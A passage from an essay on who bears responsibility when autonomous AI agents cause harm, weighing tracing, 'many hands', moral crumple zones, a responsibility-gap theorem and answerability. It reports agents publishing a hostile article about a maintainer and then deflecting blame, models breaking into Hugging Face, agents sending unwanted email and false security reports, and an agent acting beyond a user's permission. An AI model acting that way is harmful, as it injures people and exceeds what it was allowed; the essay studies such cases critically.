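The premise also requires too much foresight. People can be responsible for a harm without knowing who will suffer it, as when someone drops bottles from a roof onto a passerby. Anyone who tells a combative agent to blog about its work and answer critics without asking first can predict that it will eventually be unfair to somebody, even though nobody could have predicted that this agent would accuse Scott Shambaugh of guarding a "little fiefdom".

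The third premise is more secure. Coeckelbergh's *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2019) assumes that only humans can be responsible agents. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) concludes that attitudes such as resentment don't suit an AI system, but denies that this undermines our practice of holding people responsible.

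*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives a more practical reason. A human employee knows that misconduct may damage their future, whereas an AI system has no career to lose and prison can't deter it. Engineers can retrain it or shut it down, but that is repair rather than punishment. The agent MJ Rathbun apologised but left the article online, which few people would accept from a human.

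Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology has not created a responsibility gap. He disagrees with both pessimists who want to restrict the technology and optimists who hope to bridge the gap, because both assume the gap exists. For Tigard, holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to include new technology. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also denies that autonomous AI causes a gap.

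Tigard is right that people can respond to harm in many ways besides finding one culprit who controlled everything. But directing those responses at the agent would have done Shambaugh little good. Telling it off might change what it writes next, and perhaps its notes, but only a person could be relied on to take down the article and keep it down.

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

The first premise needs a qualification that most people already accept. A very drunk driver may be unable to avoid a pedestrian, but we still blame the driver because they chose to drink and drive. Philosophers call this tracing, because it traces blame back to an earlier point when the person did have control. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose 1998 theory of control inspired the one Matthias uses, accept tracing.

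Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He calls this "a different point" and adds that a safe alternative may not exist. He later argues that society can't do without learning machines in areas such as medical diagnosis and traffic control. That may be true of those areas, but making matplotlib slightly faster didn't require an autonomous agent that blogs, and a hobbyist can always choose not to run one.

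Tracing applies only if the person freely made an earlier choice that led to the harm and could have foreseen that kind of harm at the time. They don't need to have foreseen each step. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they took roughly 17,600 actions over several days without a human directing each one. But as DeBardeleben points out, OpenAI had instructed the system to pursue advanced hacking, reduced its tendency to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. People made those choices, and the danger they created was fairly obvious.

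Tracing works best against an operator who ignores reports. Each report gives them another chance to decide, with better information, so their responsibility rests on more than the decision to start the agent. By the time AI Village's agents emailed Rob Pike, for example, the organisers had known for two months that their agents sent unwanted email.

In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), the philosopher Manuel Vargas imagines Jeff, who deliberately makes himself obnoxious as a teenager to become more popular. Decades later, he is needlessly cruel when he lays off some employees, and he doesn't notice it. We blame him, but as a teenager he could hardly have foreseen this. Vargas concludes that tracing explains fewer of our judgements than philosophers suppose.

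The same difficulty arises if an agent rewrites its own character over several weeks. An operator who began with a mild soul document may not have foreseen where the edits would lead. Unlike Jeff's teenage self, however, the operator can check for changes each evening by reading the document.

Blame can't be traced to any earlier decision by a Cline user who didn't know that OpenClaw was on their computer, because downloading a familiar coding tool is not a choice to run an agent. Matt Robb's case is somewhere in between. He freely chose to let Muse answer his messages, but the permission prompt didn't explain what "Allow Always" covered, so he can't have foreseen much. Most of the blame traces to Meta's decision to write the prompt that way.

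Even when tracing succeeds, it supports blame only for what the person did. If MJ Rathbun's operator told the truth, they were careless but not malicious. Another operator may have been just as careless with an agent that happened never to attack anyone. The two operators deserve about the same blame, though MJ Rathbun's operator also has a victim to make amends to.

### The agent's defence of its operator

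MJ Rathbun's confused comment about bosses and employees, which The Shamblog reproduces, contains an argument that a human operator could easily make too. It has three claims:

- An employer can correct, retrain or dismiss an employee, but an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions.
- The agent can only act within the parameters it received.
- The operator's guidance came after the matplotlib attack, and a boss who corrects an employee afterwards "bears less responsibility than one who preaches restraint beforehand".

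The first claim is false. An operator can change the model, take away tools and accounts, or switch the agent off, whereas no employer can rewrite an employee's character overnight or delete their memories. If anything, operators have more control than employers, which normally means more responsibility. The claim contains some truth, because disciplining an agent won't give it a personal reason to behave better, so any pressure of that kind has to fall on the operator.

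The second claim doesn't help the operator either, because the operator chose the original parameters and could have changed them.

The third claim has some bearing on blame. A boss who warns an employee not to insult customers has evidently thought about the danger. An operator who never considered it didn't knowingly take the risk, and recklessness is usually worse than thoughtlessness. But failing to think about an obvious danger is also a fault, and keeping quiet would not lessen the blame on an employer who gave a combative new employee a company blog. Before the attack, the operator had also given the opposite of a warning by telling the agent to answer maintainers without asking.

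The timing doesn't affect what the operator should have done next. When they gave the later guidance, they knew there had been trouble, and the article was still online. The agent reported that the operator told it to work things out with maintainers and "not waste tokens arguing". Tokens are the small units of text that AI companies charge for, so this sounds at least partly like concern about cost.

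### Many hands and crumple zones

It can also be hard to blame anyone when many people contributed to a harm. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this as the problem of "many hands" and applied it to software. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The causes included faulty code, missing safety devices, poor testing and exaggerated claims of reliability, and no single person was behind all of them.

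MJ Rathbun's article had several contributors, including the operator, the company that trained the model, OpenClaw's developers and possibly the author of the Molty prompt. But one contributor's fault doesn't cancel another's. The operator stands out because only they had picked this agent's goal and could easily stop it.

Nissenbaum also warned that people use the computer as a scapegoat. In 1996, a clerk might blame a mistaken bill on "computer error" and end the conversation. "The agent acted alone" is a more convincing excuse, since the agent writes in the first person and may even apologise. It may be true that the agent chose the words, but saying so can still distract from who set it up.

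The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned of the opposite mistake in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a complex automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human may absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation. Her examples include the pilots of Air France 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left them in a confusing situation.

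Robb is a mild example, since he got the negative rating for a conversation that Muse conducted. A developer whose computer ran an agent without their knowledge could fare much worse. MJ Rathbun's operator doesn't fit the description, because they had plenty of control and never faced other people's anger under their real name.

### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to turn the responsibility gap into a theorem. They treat responsibility for an outcome as shares to divide among the people and AI agents involved. An acceptable division must meet four requirements:

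- **Attributability:** nobody gets a share unless they affected the outcome.
- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share exceeds the probability of the outcome, given what they did and knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share is large enough to matter.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 100%.

The theorem applies when people and agents influence each other in a loop. Each agent's autonomy score is the fraction of its behaviour that its supervisor wouldn't approve, multiplied by the fraction of its beliefs that can't be inferred from the supervisor's own. According to the proof, if the lowest score in the loop is A, there are some outcomes that no participant can foresee with a probability above 1 − A. With n participants, the shares of responsibility can therefore add up to at most n(1 − A). If A is greater than 1 − 1/n, this total is below 100%, and no division of responsibility can meet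 all four requirements.

For one operator and one agent, n is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. If 90% of the agent's behaviour is outside approval and 80% of its beliefs are hidden, A is 0.72, which is above the threshold. Each participant can then bear at most 28% of the responsibility, so nobody bears the remaining 44%. More auditing doesn't help unless it also makes the agent less autonomous.

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the result on 3,000 randomly generated groups, and it held every time. They acknowledge that this checks only whether the model is internally consistent, not whether it describes real agents.

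The theorem is a fairly poor fit for one operator with one agent. An operator who reads the agent's reports and responds forms a loop with it, but one who sets a goal and never looks again doesn't. The theorem places no limit on such one-way arrangements, so it can't excuse the most neglectful operators. The proof is also weaker for two participants, because it limits what an agent can foresee by pointing to the hidden reasoning of other autonomous agents, and here there are none.

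The model also keeps everyone's way of behaving fixed during the period it examines. This leaves out the earlier decisions to start the agent, write its soul document and stop reading its messages, the ones that matter for tracing.

The requirements themselves are doubtful. Suppose someone loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger, and the stranger dies. The chance of a shot was one in six, so the foreseeability rule limits the shooter to about 17% of the responsibility for the death. But we would still hold the shooter fully responsible, because they knew the risk and blame requires no more foresight than that.

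Completeness is no better supported, although Tibebu and Shemtaga defend it partly by citing a legal rule that lets a victim claim full compensation from any one of several wrongdoers. Under that rule each wrongdoer owes 100%, so the shares add up to far more than the whole. Their model also assigns the software a share of responsibility. If only humans can be responsible, the operator in the example is still limited to 28%, and any autonomy in the software leaves some responsibility unassigned.

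The theorem shows that an organisation can't always divide responsibility into percentages that match what each participant could predict. This may matter to a trading firm whose staff and agents constantly react to one another, but it doesn't excuse MJ Rathbun's operator.

### Answering without being to blame

So far the question has mostly been about blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that responsibility takes several forms, each of which can have its own gap.

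| Form of responsibility | What it means | MJ Rathbun's operator |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for wrongdoing | To blame for carelessness, though not for ordering the attack if their account is true |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons and actions to other people | Published the instructions, but couldn't explain the article |
| Public accountability | A public body's duty to explain itself to the public | Doesn't apply to a hobbyist |
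| Active responsibility | Recognising and acting on a duty to prevent harm | Protected their own privacy, but did little for strangers |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise Matthias for treating the first gap as the whole problem. They also discuss Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who accept that some harm will be nobody's fault. Bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took proper care, and society tolerates this if the risk is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what proper care means for AI. Their reply is fair, but it doesn't excuse an operator whose soul document lacked even the software's default cautions.

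Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) make the duty to explain central to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They accept that nobody can approve every action of a busy agent, and place most of the oversight before and after it acts. The operator first writes down the agent's purposes, its limits, the values it should respect and when it must ask. Later, the operator reviews what the agent did and revises the instructions.

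Their main example is an agent that manages a professor's email. It has a decent reason each time it declines a meeting with a student, such as a full diary, but over a week the refusals deprive students of supervision. The students can then demand an explanation from the professor, even if she took every reasonable precaution.

Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability, "strict" because it doesn't depend on fault. The professor may reply that the refusals were justified, or that they were wrong but she couldn't reasonably have known. If neither is true, she may be blamed. Failing to read what the agent did would count as a fault.

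The philosopher David Shoemaker has objected that nobody can answer for a harm they had no opportunity to avoid. Baum and colleagues reply that there are two kinds of opportunity. The professor could not have stopped an unforeseeable email as it went out, but she could have taken precautions against that type of harm beforehand. This reply is convincing for anyone who chose to run an agent. It also explains why the Cline user, who never had the earlier opportunity, does not have to answer for the harm.

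The account fits an absent hobbyist less well, because the duty it describes comes from roles, such as supervising students, and a hobbyist has no professional role towards matplotlib's maintainers. But drivers have duties to pedestrians they have never met, simply because they are driving. Someone who releases an agent among strangers seems to be in a similar position.

On this account, the operator and the company that built the system can each be fully answerable for the same harm. This is more plausible than the theorem's fixed 100%, but Baum and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't settle who should pay compensation. DeBardeleben adds that accountability has to shape the set-up before the agent acts, or it will mainly mean investigating afterwards. In particular, agents need a separation of duties like the one auditors look for among people. An OpenClaw agent with a broad goal lacks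 this by default.

Trystan Goetze argues in *Mind the Gap* (2022) that computing professionals must take responsibility for the systems they design even when they aren't to blame for the harm. Goetze calls this vicarious responsibility, meaning responsibility for what someone or something else has done, and bases it on the designers' "moral entanglement" with their systems. Similarly, a parent whose child breaks a neighbour's window usually apologises and offers to pay, even if supervision could not have prevented it. The same reasoning extends naturally to operators, who choose an agent's goal and benefit from the results.

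The duties to answer, to repair and to stop can therefore exist without blame. They have different grounds, so they don't all fall on the same people.

| | Operator who ignored reports | Careful operator, unforeseeable harm | Person who discovers an unknown agent on their computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | Yes, for carelessness | No | No |
| Answer | Yes | Yes, because they chose to run it | Only to tell what they know |
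| Repair | Yes | At least a correction and an apology | Only to remove what others can't |
| Stop | Yes | Yes, until they have fixed the cause | Yes, once they know |

The duty to repair is the most debatable one for a careful operator, for much the same reasons that strict liability is debatable. Since the victim never agreed to the risk, it seems fair for the operator to make at least small repairs, such as a correction that may take ten minutes. It's less clear that a careful hobbyist must compensate a maintainer for a lost weekend.

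The duty to stop an agent has the simplest basis, which is the ability to do so. A developer who finds an agent sending false security reports from their account may be the only person who can end it quickly, even though they did nothing to cause it. If they then leave it running, they would be to blame for that choice.

### What a shrug breaches

Suppose an operator learns that their agent has published lies about someone, says "I didn't tell it to do that", and carries on. The operator may have a good defence against the charge of ordering the article, but still breaches all three duties by failing to explain what instructions the agent had, correct the lies or prevent another attack.

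Matthias's argument can't excuse an operator who does nothing after a complaint. His premises concern the machine's actions, over which the operator may have had little control, but doing nothing is the operator's own action. They know what has happened, they can take the article down, and no learning machine makes the decision for them.

MJ Rathbun's operator did at least publish the agent's instructions, though about six days late, which was better than offering no explanation. "I don't know why it wrote that" can be an honest answer if the person also shares everything they do know.

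Some operators ensure in advance that nobody can ask them about anything that goes wrong, by giving their agent a throwaway account and no contact address. This breaches the duty to answer even if the agent behaves well, just as driving without number plates is wrong even if there is no accident.
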